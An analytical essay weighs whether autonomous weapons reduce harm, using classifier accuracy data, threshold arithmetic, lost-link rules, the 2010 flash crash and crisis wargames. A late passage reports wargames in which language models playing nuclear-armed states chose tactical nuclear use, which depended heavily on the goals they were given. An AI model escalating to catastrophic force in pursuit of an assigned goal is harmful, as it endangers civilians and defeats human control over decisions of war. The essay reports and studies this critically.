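1. The camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel.
2. The model combines neighbouring numbers into simple features, such as edges, and combines those into larger ones, such as a turret or a row of wheels. Training has set how much weight each feature gets.
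3. The model gives each class on its list a score. A higher score means that the features look more like the training pictures of that class.
4. A formula turns the scores into confidences that add up to 100%.
5. If the confidence for a target class is above a threshold set by the designers or the commander, the system reports a target.

A common formula for the fourth step is the softmax. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the confidence in class k is

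p(k) = e^z(k) / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + ...).

If the scores are 4 for a tank, 2 for a lorry and 1 for a car, the model reports a tank with 84% confidence. If training had doubled every score, the order would be the same, but the confidence would rise to 98%.

A model's confidence score measures how strongly one label beats the others on its list. It can be read as the chance of being right only if testers have checked that the two match, using pictures like the ones the weapon will encounter. A simple model with labels only for tanks, lorries and cars has to divide its confidence among those three even when the picture shows a combine harvester. Designers can add a "none of these" label, but they cannot collect examples of everything a weapon might encounter.

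### What happens when conditions change

A model can learn to identify a target by its background. If most of the tanks in its training pictures are in open fields and most of the lorries are on roads, the model may treat a field as evidence of a tank. It will then do well in tests that use similar pictures but fail when tanks drive on roads. Snow hides edges, and on a hot afternoon the ground can look as warm as an engine in an infrared image. A new camera or viewing angle changes the pixel values even if the tank is the same. People also find some of these conditions difficult, but they can use what they know about things like snow to interpret what they see.

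In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, with a stated confidence of 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. If Arkin's ethical governor had relied on that program with a confidence threshold of 85%, it would have accepted identifications that were mostly wrong.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, but less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Livingstone reports these figures in her article, which Air Force Times also carried.

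An average like this can hide large differences between good and bad conditions. If a third of the test pictures were taken in bad conditions and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 75% of the others right. If half were taken in bad conditions, that figure rises to 90%. A commander who knew only the average would trust the software too little in good conditions and far too much in bad ones.

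### Camouflage, decoys and the threshold

An enemy will try to create unfamiliar conditions. Nets and branches break up the outline of a tank, which lowers the model's score for "tank". A decoy, such as a rubber tank with a heater inside, raises the score by imitating the shape and warmth that the model has learned to associate with a real one. Decoys fool people too, but a person may wonder why a tank has left no tracks in the mud. An enemy who captures a drone can also test decoys against its software until one works.

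Striking a decoy wastes a munition, and if the decoy is beside a house, the strike can also kill the family inside. Camouflage endangers civilians less obviously, because it tempts the attacker to lower the threshold for identifying a target. The invented figures below show what could happen in an area with 100 camouflaged tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| Threshold | Tanks found | Civilian vehicles taken for tanks | Share of reported targets that are civilian |
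|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 80% | 65 | 25 | 28% |
| 50% | 85 | 150 | 64% |

A fully autonomous weapon attacks whatever passes the threshold. At a threshold of 95%, it misses most of the tanks. Lowering the threshold to 80% lets it find 20 more, but raises the number of civilian vehicles it attacks from five to 25. If a person must approve each attack, the software can run at 80% and the person can reject its mistakes. An operator who recognised 20 of the 25 civilian vehicles would bring the wrongful attacks back down to five. If the operator rejected only a few real tanks, the weapon would still destroy more tanks than it would at 95% without an operator.

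### Ukrainian drones

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones for use at the front. He told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator so that civilians do not come under attack. Every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Livingstone also leaves that decision to an operator.

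Matviyuk estimates how often the software misses targets but gives no figure for how often it mistakes something else for a target. A drone could find fewer than half of the enemy's vehicles and still be right nearly every time it reported one. He also makes drones that need an operator, so he has a commercial reason to defend them, though he hopes to reduce the operator's role over time. He considers automatic targeting effective in a massive offensive, where the targets are in the open. Fixed bases are also easier to recognise, but the school at Minab was a fixed site too.

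Software can raise a drone's hit rate without improving the choice of targets, so a high hit rate isn't evidence that the software identifies targets well. In an invented example, operators send out 100 drones and choose the wrong target for ten of them. Without terminal guidance, 30 of the drones hit their chosen targets, because jamming cuts the link to many of the others. With terminal guidance, 70 hit. If the drones with wrong targets hit as often as the rest, the number of wrongful hits also rises, from three to seven.

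Software can follow a tank that a person has marked by finding the same object in each video frame, without being able to recognise tanks. A drone that searches for its own target has to distinguish tanks from tractors, buses and burnt-out wrecks. The Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three civilians, apparently picked out propane tanks. If so, its software may have recognised its target correctly even though the strike killed civilians.

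### The one direct comparison

In the Pentagon data on Maven, human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly, compared with Maven's 60%. This is direct evidence that people were better than one important military system at one kind of identification.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Livingstone does not say whether the analysts had the same pictures and as much time as the software, or how they did in bad weather. The account also combines two very different mistakes, missing a tank and mistaking a tractor for one. The data are at least two years old, and the software may well have improved since. Maven is also a planning system rather than a weapon's seeker.

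Even so, the figures can show how a person might help a less accurate machine. If the person and the software make mistakes independently, they are both right about 50.4% of objects (0.84 × 0.60) and both wrong about 6.4% (0.16 × 0.40). If a weapon attacked only when the two agreed, at most about 11% of those identifications would be wrong (6.4 / 56.8), compared with 16% for the person alone and 40% for the software alone.

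Requiring the operator's label to match the machine's would prevent the weapon from attacking at least 43% of objects, because the two labels would differ. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent, because fog affects both people and cameras, and operators who see the machine's label first tend to agree with it.

This second check would still have some value when software first became better than people. Suppose the software identified 95% of objects correctly and people still identified 84%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only 0.8% of objects, so at most 1% of the identifications they agreed on would be wrong. But they would disagree about roughly a fifth of objects, and the software would usually be right when they did. A military would probably drop the person if it cared mainly about destroying targets, but it might keep the person if it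 cared mainly about avoiding wrongful attacks.

### Recognising a person is not enough

A tank is a military objective because of what it is, and much of that is visible from outside. A person is a lawful target because of the group he belongs to or what he is doing, and he loses that status if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. None of these conditions has a fixed appearance. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a shepherd. In an infrared picture, a wounded man lying in a ditch can look the same as a sniper. Raised hands may mean surrender, but they can be hard to see from directly above.

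More training pictures would help with uniforms and weapons, but for the harder cases someone would first have to label the pictures correctly. An analyst who labelled the Kabul footage on the day of the strike might have marked Ahmadi as a terrorist, and a model trained on many such labels would repeat the analysts' mistakes. The law also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about whether he is one. It does not define doubt as a percentage, so the designers of an autonomous weapon would have to choose one.

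The problem is much worse where civilians greatly outnumber fighters. In a city of 100,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters, a machine that recognises 95% of the fighters and wrongly marks 5% of the civilians would mark 95 fighters and 4,995 civilians. About 98% of the people it marked would be civilians. In a trench with 100 soldiers and no civilians, the same machine would make none of these mistakes, though it might still attack soldiers who were trying to surrender. This supports Arkin's preference for using autonomous weapons in wars between states, away from civilians.

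The same arithmetic applies to people. Lavender's operators reportedly checked little more than whether a target was a man, and the Kabul crew misidentified their target after watching it for eight hours. A machine might do better, but there appears to be no published test that compares people and machines at telling fighters from civilians, or at recognising people who are surrendering or wounded. Such a test would have to give both the same footage and the same time, include people who were surrendering or wounded, and count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets. It would also have to test people who approve or refuse a machine's proposed targets, because that is the alternative to a fully autonomous weapon.

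## When the operator is too slow or cannot be reached

An operator who recognises targets better than the machine cannot help if an incoming missile will hit before they can respond, or if jamming has cut the link to the weapon. Whether removing the operator in such cases reduces harm depends on what the military would do otherwise. It might hold fire, use a cruder weapon, or find another way to reach an operator.

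### Missiles that arrive in seconds

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. If a ship's radar is h₁ metres above the water and the missile flies at h₂ metres, the radar can first see it at a distance, in kilometres, of about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂).

A radar at a height of 20 metres can first detect a missile flying at five metres when it is roughly 28 kilometres away. The speeds below are round figures, and the ten seconds for each approval is an assumption.

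| | Slower missile (280 metres a second) | Faster missile (700 metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 99 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Time over the last two kilometres | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Missiles one operator could approve shots at, one after another | 9 | 3 |

The last row overstates the time available, because the ship's own missiles also need time to launch and reach their targets. Even so, an operator could approve a shot at a single missile of either kind. A dozen arriving together would be too many, so the size of the salvo matters as much as its speed.

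Aegis can handle far more. Its radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. A training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, explains how another American system, the Ship Self-Defense System, gets from a radar signal to a shot:

1. The software combines what the ship's radars, electronic listening equipment and IFF have detected into one track for each object.
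2. It works out which objects are threats, ranks them and helps to assign weapons.
3. In one setting, it shows the operators a recommendation to attack. In automatic mode, it fires.

Automatic mode therefore changes only the last step. The ship can also jam the incoming missile, launch a decoy, or release chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. A crew could in principle automate these responses and still approve every shot, since a decoy is much less likely than a shot to kill someone by mistake. But a missile that follows a decoy may then lock onto another ship.

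The US Navy built the Phalanx gun as a last defence against missiles, to respond faster than a person can to threats "seconds from impact" (Kunstmann 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). A missile covers the last two kilometres in three to seven seconds, which is too short for anyone to examine a target. The crew's decision is therefore whether to switch the gun to automatic before the missile arrives.

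However, the same gun does not always fire by itself. Kunstmann notes that the Navy adapted the Phalanx for C-RAM, whose operators approve each shot. C-RAM often protects air bases, where a wrong shot could easily hit friendly aircraft overhead. Less may also be at stake, because a mortar round that gets through might kill a few people, while a missile could sink a ship. The case for automatic fire therefore depends only partly on how fast the gun has to react.

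### Why more than 30 countries accept automatic fire

If a crew insists on approving every shot against a large salvo, some of the missiles will probably hit. Scharre therefore considers automatic defences clearly valuable, and more than 30 countries have acquired them. He also says militaries use them narrowly, to defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard. The weapons attack objects rather than people, and the crew can physically disable them.

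Limiting a weapon to attacking objects protects people on the ground better than people in the air. The Patriot also attacks only objects, but it killed three airmen in 2003.

A crew on the spot is a stronger safeguard than a supervisor far away. The crew's commands travel by wire, so an enemy cannot jam them, and the crew can disable the weapon by hand if the software stops responding. A remote supervisor can rely only on the software, and a hacker who made the weapon attack the wrong targets might also lock the supervisor out. American policy does not require a crew on the spot. The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review even when they defend vessels with nobody aboard.

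An off switch rarely saves the first wrong target, because the gun may have finished firing before anyone understands what is happening. It matters more beforehand, when a commander decides whether to allow automatic fire at all. Let q be the chance that an approaching object is a missile, M the number of people a missile would kill, and W the number who would die if the ship shot down something else. Assuming the shot always works, firing saves lives on average if

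q × M > (1 − q) × W, which means q > W / (M + W).

Suppose a missile would kill 30 of the crew. If the object might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, firing saves lives on average when the probability that it is a missile is above about 6%. If it might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, that probability has to be above about 91%. Automatic mode is therefore much easier to justify during a battle on the open sea than beside a civilian air route, even if the software is equally accurate in both places.

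### Three rules for a lost link

A drone that depends on a radio link needs instructions for what to do when the link fails. Scharre describes three possible rules.

| Rule | Attack targets that a person has already approved | Use lethal force to defend itself | Attack new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No; only jamming or other non-lethal measures | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, within limits | No |
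| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fail-safe drone that has lost contact with its operator can still kill, for example by destroying a bridge that a person chose as the target earlier, much as a cruise missile would. Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* counts this as semi-autonomous, even though nobody can now call off the attack.

An enemy with a jammer can exploit either extreme. Jamming a fail-safe drone protects every target that nobody has approved yet. A fail-deadly drone changes from a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one when jammed, so the enemy chooses when the operator loses control, which could be while the drone is over a town.

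The fail-dangerous rule works only if the software can recognise an attack. A fishing boat that comes closer out of curiosity might look much like one sent to capture the drone, and confusing the two is riskier if the drone may shoot first. Scharre thinks a limited right of self-defence could still be worthwhile. But Arkin hoped robots could hold fire because nobody is aboard, and an army that takes this seriously could accept losing the drone.

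A drone that no longer responds to commands is a problem even if it never attacks the wrong target. Scharre compares it to a "mad guard dog" and to a minefield laid by accident, since friendly forces would have to keep out of its way. He accepts that the fail-deadly rule may occasionally reduce the overall risk to friendly forces. He gives no example, but one might be a remotely supervised gun that loses contact during a missile attack.

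A military that fears hacking might be tempted to cut the link on purpose. Scharre calls this "a strange choice", because an enemy could still plant malicious software during maintenance, perhaps on a USB stick. The operators would then have no way to regain control.

### A target behind the jamming

Suppose a mobile rocket launcher is somewhere in an area where jamming has cut the radio link. An army could hold fire, strike coordinates that a person approved earlier, shell the whole area, or send a munition that searches for the launcher by itself. The table below uses invented figures and includes a fixed target for comparison.

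| Option | Rounds fired per target destroyed | Civilian deaths per round | Civilian deaths per target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | None | None directly, but the target survives |
| Guided strike on a fixed target at approved coordinates | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Guided strike where the launcher was last seen | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Unguided shells over the area | 50 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
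| Searching munition, 5% misidentification | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Searching munition, 25% misidentification | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The formula for the searching munition is

civilian deaths per target destroyed = m × d / s,

where m is the share of munitions that attack civilians by mistake, d is the number of deaths per mistake, and s is the share that destroy the target. The table assumes two deaths per mistake and a 50% success rate. With 5% misidentification, the munition costs a fifth as many civilian lives as shelling.

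That advantage disappears once misidentification reaches 25%. It also disappears if the success rate falls to 10%, because the army then has to launch ten munitions, each with the same chance of a mistake, for every launcher it destroys. The experimental US Air Force program that was right only a quarter of the time in real conditions could easily have done worse than the shells.

Shelling is also a low standard for comparison. Firing 50 unguided shells into an area where civilians live may be unlawful, and an army that would never do so cannot credit autonomy with preventing those deaths. In the table, guided strikes on fixed targets kill fewer people than the searching munition and do not need a machine to choose targets, so the case for the searching munition is strongest when the target moves.

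Holding fire kills nobody directly, but the launcher may go on to kill people. Let x be the number of civilians it would kill if it survived. Sending one munition with 5% misidentification costs 0.1 civilian lives on average and has a 50% chance of preventing those x deaths, so it reduces the total only if

0.5 × x > 0.1, which means x > 0.2.

A launcher that fires at a town every night easily passes this test, but a supply truck far from any town may not. If it doesn't, waiting until the link returns is more humane.

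Munitions that search a wide area have been possible for decades, yet Scharre found very few in service. In the 1980s the US Navy had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. In anecdotal accounts, naval officers said nobody had properly understood how to use it. Crews seldom knew where to send it, and when they did, an ordinary homing missile would have been enough. The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1990s.

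The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American loitering munition from the same decade, never entered service. Its developers later added a human in the loop, as did the makers of the Harop, the successor to the Harpy. Scharre thinks militaries have practical reasons to prefer a link to an operator, since a weapon that searches alone may hit friendly forces or miss and waste an expensive munition. In the formula, an operator can lower m and raise s.

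### How drone crews in Ukraine get around jamming

Jamming is now an everyday problem for drone crews in Ukraine. According to CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), the Ukrainian company Saker claimed in 2023 that its Saker Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Nobody had independently verified the claim, and even if it is true, it does not show how many of the targets were the right ones.

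Crews can also keep a person in the loop by changing frequencies or flying a second drone high above the first to relay its signal. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack the pilot began before losing the link, though the pilot can no longer call it off.

Fibre-optic drones are controlled through a cable instead of by radio. Each drone unwinds a very thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and the fibre carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. An enemy has no radio signal to jam or trace back to the crew. Russia and Ukraine have both used these drones in large numbers since about 2024.

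The pilot of a fibre-optic drone has a clear picture until impact and can turn away if a civilian appears, though this does not protect civilians from a pilot who wants to kill them. Suppose the searching munition in the example had a cable, and its operator called off four out of five mistaken attacks but no attacks on real targets. Civilian deaths would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 per target destroyed.

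The cable limits the drone's range. Spools of 10 or 20 kilometres are common, and longer ones add weight and leave less room for explosives. A drone on a cable cannot reach a launcher 200 kilometres behind the front. The fibre can also catch on trees or break, so the drone still needs a lost-link rule, as other drones do.

For attacks further away, Scharre suggests jam-resistant radio links to a person who stays behind the drones in a nearby aircraft or vehicle and approves their targets. These links have a short range and carry little data, but even at the speed of an old 56-kilobit modem, a 50-kilobyte photograph arrives in about seven seconds. That is fast enough to attack a radar or a parked launcher, but not to stop a missile.

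A military that wants to use hundreds of drones at once may still have too few operators to look at the photographs. It could reduce that shortage by training more operators or launching fewer drones at a time.

### Places with few civilians

A submarine has to stay silent before and during combat, because its signals could reveal where it is. Sparrow concludes that remotely operated submarines can have no major role in a future naval battle. He also notes that anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets. Autonomy therefore has one of its strongest justifications in the deep sea, where the risk to civilians is also among the lowest.

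Scharre agrees that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in such places if they kept tight limits on time and area. One such weapon, the PMK-2, a mine that releases a torpedo, was already in service when he wrote for Just Security. He named it and the Harpy as the only two fully autonomous weapons then in existence.

In the deep sea, where there are no civilians, using an autonomous weapon would hardly change the number of civilian deaths. It might save some of its own side's sailors, because the alternative would often be a crewed submarine. This case supports the claim that autonomous weapons can be acceptable, which is weaker than the claim that they are more humane.

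Such a weapon could also sink a friendly or neutral submarine. Sparrow points out that nearer the surface it would have to tell warships from merchant ships, and that a foreign warship may only be passing through the enemy's waters. A depth limit that kept the torpedo too deep to hit ships would remove much of this danger without requiring the torpedo to recognise anything.

Sparrow also thinks machines can readily distinguish military from civilian objects in air-to-air combat and when attacking artillery or air defences. His confidence about aircraft seems too high, given that a Patriot computer classified a British jet as a missile. He also includes, more hesitantly, areas that civilians have had enough warning to leave. Some people will be too old, ill or frightened to leave, and they keep their legal protection if they stay.

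Another proposal is a "surrender beacon" that forces would switch on when they stop fighting. Sparrow considers this somewhat more feasible for ships and vehicles than for soldiers on foot. The beacon would still not protect a crew too badly hurt to switch it on, or one whose ship had lost power.

### Why speed is a poor reason to attack people

Scharre regards the military value of fully autonomous weapons aimed at people as "questionable, at best". People move slowly. In the five seconds an operator might take to approve a shot, someone running at five metres a second covers 25 metres, while the faster missile in the earlier table covers 3.5 kilometres. He adds that mass infantry attacks on defended positions have not worked well since the machine gun was invented.

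He also doesn't think a lost link makes much difference. Where an enemy jams communications heavily, he expects the targets most worth attacking to be radars, missile launchers, airfields and aircraft. An unattended vehicle might need some defence against people who tamper with it, but he thinks non-lethal measures would usually be most suitable.

The war in Ukraine has weakened the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary. Jamming is heavy along the front line, where drone crews often hunt individual soldiers, but drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable can reach that far and are not affected by radio jamming. An army that wants to attack soldiers there can therefore still have a person approve each attack.

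A country with a long border and few troops might want guns that fire at intruders without approval. This would save labour more than time. Even if the guns needed approval to fire, one operator could watch many of them, as long as only a few detected an intruder at once.

A weapon sent to kill a particular person whom a human has chosen is semi-autonomous, as Scharre notes, but its software could still mistake someone else for the target.

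### Software that can only refuse

Software can also have the power to stop an attack but not to start one. Arkin's ethical governor would work this way if an operator also had to approve each attack. C-RAM already has such a veto, because its gun will not fire into the sectors the software marks around friendly aircraft. Similarly, a missile could turn towards empty ground if its camera detected a child.

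This kind of autonomy is most useful when the link to the operator has failed. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a military truck, the enemy then jams the link, and a school bus pulls up beside the truck while the missile is on its way. Software on board the missile might still be able to call off the attack after the operator no longer can.

In an invented example, operators approve 1,000 attacks, and civilians enter the area after approval in 40 of them. The software detects the civilians in half of these cases, preventing 20 harmful attacks, but it also wrongly aborts 5% of the other 960, stopping 48 legitimate ones. If it detected no civilians, all 40 harmful attacks would go ahead, as they would without the software.

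Sparrow criticises weapons that would make their own decisions and ask a person for help only in difficult cases. He argues that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgments, we cannot trust it to recognise when its judgments are unreliable. This objection applies less to a machine that can only veto a person's decision to attack, because if the machine misses a danger, the person's decision stands. A fully autonomous weapon could have the same veto, but no operator could veto its attacks.

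A timer is a much simpler way to withhold force. In 1996 governments amended the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to set standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must deactivate nearly all the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but it doesn't make an active mine any better at distinguishing a child from a soldier.

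An enemy can exploit a veto. If missiles turn away from children, the enemy may put dummies beside every truck, or force real children to stand there. A wrong refusal can also be deadly in defence, for example if a rocket passes through a sector where the gun may not fire.

Commanders and operators may also undermine the software's veto. If commanders can override it, it is only a warning, like those that officials reportedly ignored before the strike on the school in Minab. Operators may check targets less carefully because they expect the software to catch their mistakes, as some American personnel reportedly did with Maven. Designers could reduce this risk by running the software's check only after the operator has approved the attack, so that nobody sees a reassuring result before deciding.

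## Whether faster weapons make a crisis harder to stop

People can die if an operator delays while a missile is on its way. But when two countries are close to war and not yet fighting, a delay may give somebody time to discover that the first shot was a mistake.

Scharre recounts that in 2003, the day after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody died. The pilot and the battery were on the same side, and the exchange went no further.

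Suppose drones from two hostile countries patrol the same stretch of sea, and each side has programmed its drones to return fire without human approval. A faulty sensor makes one of them shoot. The other side's drones shoot back within seconds, and the first side's drones fire again. By the time an officer learns the first shot was an error, both governments have real losses to respond to. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the dangers people expect from military AI.

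A simple model shows when speed matters. Let k be the average number of shots that each shot provokes in reply, and n the number of rounds before people stop the exchange. Then

total shots = 1 + k + k² + ... + kⁿ.

If people need two minutes to recognise the error and call a halt, there is time for 24 rounds when the machines respond every five seconds, but only three when operators must approve each response and a round therefore takes 40 seconds.

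| Shots provoked by each shot (k) | Total with automatic replies | Total with approved replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 |
| 1.5 | About 50,500, or until the ammunition runs out | 8 |

Speed matters a great deal when each side answers with more fire than it received. If most shots go unanswered, the exchange dies out by itself and speed hardly matters. Human operators can slow the exchange, and they can also refuse to fire back, which lowers the average number of shots fired in reply to each shot. But engineers can lower that number too, for instance by programming a drone to withdraw when it is shot at.

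### The crash of 6 May 2010

American stock markets have already had a runaway exchange between rival machines. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, prices collapsed and rebounded within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official account by the staffs of two American regulators, which centres on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

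1. At 2:32 in the afternoon, with the market already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.
2. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first. Then they began selling as well.
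4. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
5. All this trading raised the volume, which made the company's program sell faster.
6. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.

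The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Some individual shares kept falling after the pause, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

The fifth step is the feedback loop, which Kyle thinks probably increased the damage, as he writes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. With invented round numbers, a program that sells 9% of the volume sells 900 contracts a minute when the market trades 10,000. If the volume rises eightfold, roughly as it did that afternoon, the program sells 7,200 a minute, even if the extra trades are only computers swapping the same contracts. The real program did what its users had set it to do. Testing it alone would not have revealed the problem, which came from how other firms' programs reacted.

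The causes of the crash are still in dispute. Kirilenko and his colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause it but made it worse by selling just as buyers were running out. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. An official at one of the regulators called him "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that helped cause the crash. Scharre suspects several causes, possibly including a trader who exploited the predictable reactions of other people's programs. An enemy could exploit a fleet of drones in the same way, by staging an incident that makes them shoot.

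Regulators responded by adding more automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers. On one day in August 2015, these halted trading more than 1,000 times. Smaller crashes have continued, so the halts limit the damage without removing the cause.

### What the crash can tell us about war

Scharre uses the crash as a warning about autonomous weapons, and much of the comparison holds. Like trading firms, military rivals hide their software from one another, so they can't test how their machines will interact. They also gain from acting first.

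But an automatic pause in trading stopped the fall in the E-mini. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange's owner, CME Group, reported that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. Nobody could have read the screen in that time, let alone approved each trade. The crash therefore supports automatic limits at least as strongly as it supports human approval.

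The comparison with financial markets fails because, as Scharre points out, no outside body can halt a war. The exchange paused trading for everyone at once, so no firm lost anything to a rival by stopping. A fleet of drones that held fire for five seconds while its enemy kept shooting might be destroyed. Stopping the fighting also would not bring back a sunken ship in the way that returning buyers bring prices back up.

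In other respects, war should be easier to slow down than a market. Drones have to fly to their targets, they run out of ammunition, and a government can decide to ignore a loss. Cyberattacks come closer to the speed of trading. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation expects defences against them to operate without a human in the loop, because waiting for a person would make the defence fail.

### Petrov's decision

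On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense for the Americans to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he suspected the new computer system, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

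Petrov's advantage was that he had a good idea, independent of the faulty satellites, of what an American attack would look like. Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in his place and answers, "Whatever it was programmed to do." A programmer could have added a rule to distrust warnings of small attacks, but only by anticipating the problem.

Petrov's case proves that a person can catch such an error under great pressure. It does not prove that he prevented a nuclear war, because his superiors might also have dismissed the alarm. Nor does it show how often officers would judge correctly. Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack by five missiles. The crew of the Vincennes also had a few minutes, and in that time they became convinced that an airliner was a fighter.

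Soviet leaders could have used extra time to call Washington on the hotline, but they would have learned little from a denial, because the Americans would also have denied a real attack.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz worries that AI could leave no one to reject a false alarm, as Petrov did. A military that trusts its warning software might employ fewer officers to watch it, or the officers might trust it too much to overrule it. The software would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are few real ones. However, he notes that software that detects a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. A country could have both fast sensors and weapons that fire only with a person's approval.

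### RAND's wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to study how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis. In a wargame, people play governments or commanders and respond to each other's moves. The report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), is based on a single game. Wong wrote in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was set in a world where China was the strongest power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance its power. Everybody had autonomous weapons.

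The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
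3. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank a cargo ship with nobody aboard.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with a crew, causing the first deaths.
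6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the United States said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but the sequence of moves gives only limited support for this. The missile defences near the Senkakus, which were on the fastest settings, provoked no one. Human players decided to sink the submarine in response to repeated Chinese attacks. Confusion about what China's AI was trying to do seems to have mattered at least as much as speed.

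One game also cannot show what would have happened if the same players had needed to approve every attack. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that much of the value of games played only once or twice comes from seeing how players reach their decisions. By that standard, RAND's most interesting finding may be that players changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve. Handing control to a machine can work as a threat because it removes the chance that a frightened operator will hold back.

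### Later games and studies

*Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 study of this kind of threat, argues that leaders can threaten nuclear use more credibly by switching on an automated system than by keeping the decision entirely in human hands. Switching it on might also frighten the leaders themselves, because they could lose control of the result. If the argument is right, a government might deliberately remove the human during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

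The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared an American security council led by AI with one led by people. The team playing China was more willing to act aggressively against the AI. The human council decided not to use force to defend two groups of outlying islands, but it sent ships to run China's blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The players on the China team were all Americans, who may have misjudged how China would treat an AI opponent.

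More recent war games have used language models as the players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that Kenneth Payne found that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of his simulations. In their own games, models playing two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute avoided war, even after one country received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks occurred only when League and Dawson instructed that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

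They ran each version only a few times, and they admit their games differed from Payne's in more than one way. Even so, how readily a model escalates may depend heavily on the goal people give it, and the same could be true of a weapon ordered to hold an area regardless of losses. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne expects AI to help with urgent decisions such as choosing targets and judging escalation, though perhaps not with launching nuclear weapons.

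These games vary who makes national decisions. No published game appears to vary only whether weapons wait for human approval.

### When nobody is aboard

Robots might also calm a crisis, because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crew. Wong said the first deaths in RAND's game "really raised the temperature". According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and more likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire.

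But in the game, China seems to have attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft partly because it thought that doing so carried little risk. Those attacks brought in the forces that sank its submarine. The loss of an uncrewed craft may therefore provoke a weaker response, but rivals may also attack such craft more often. If, to use invented figures, a country were half as likely to retaliate for a lost drone as for a lost crewed aircraft, but its rival attacked drones three times as often, the number of retaliations would rise by half.

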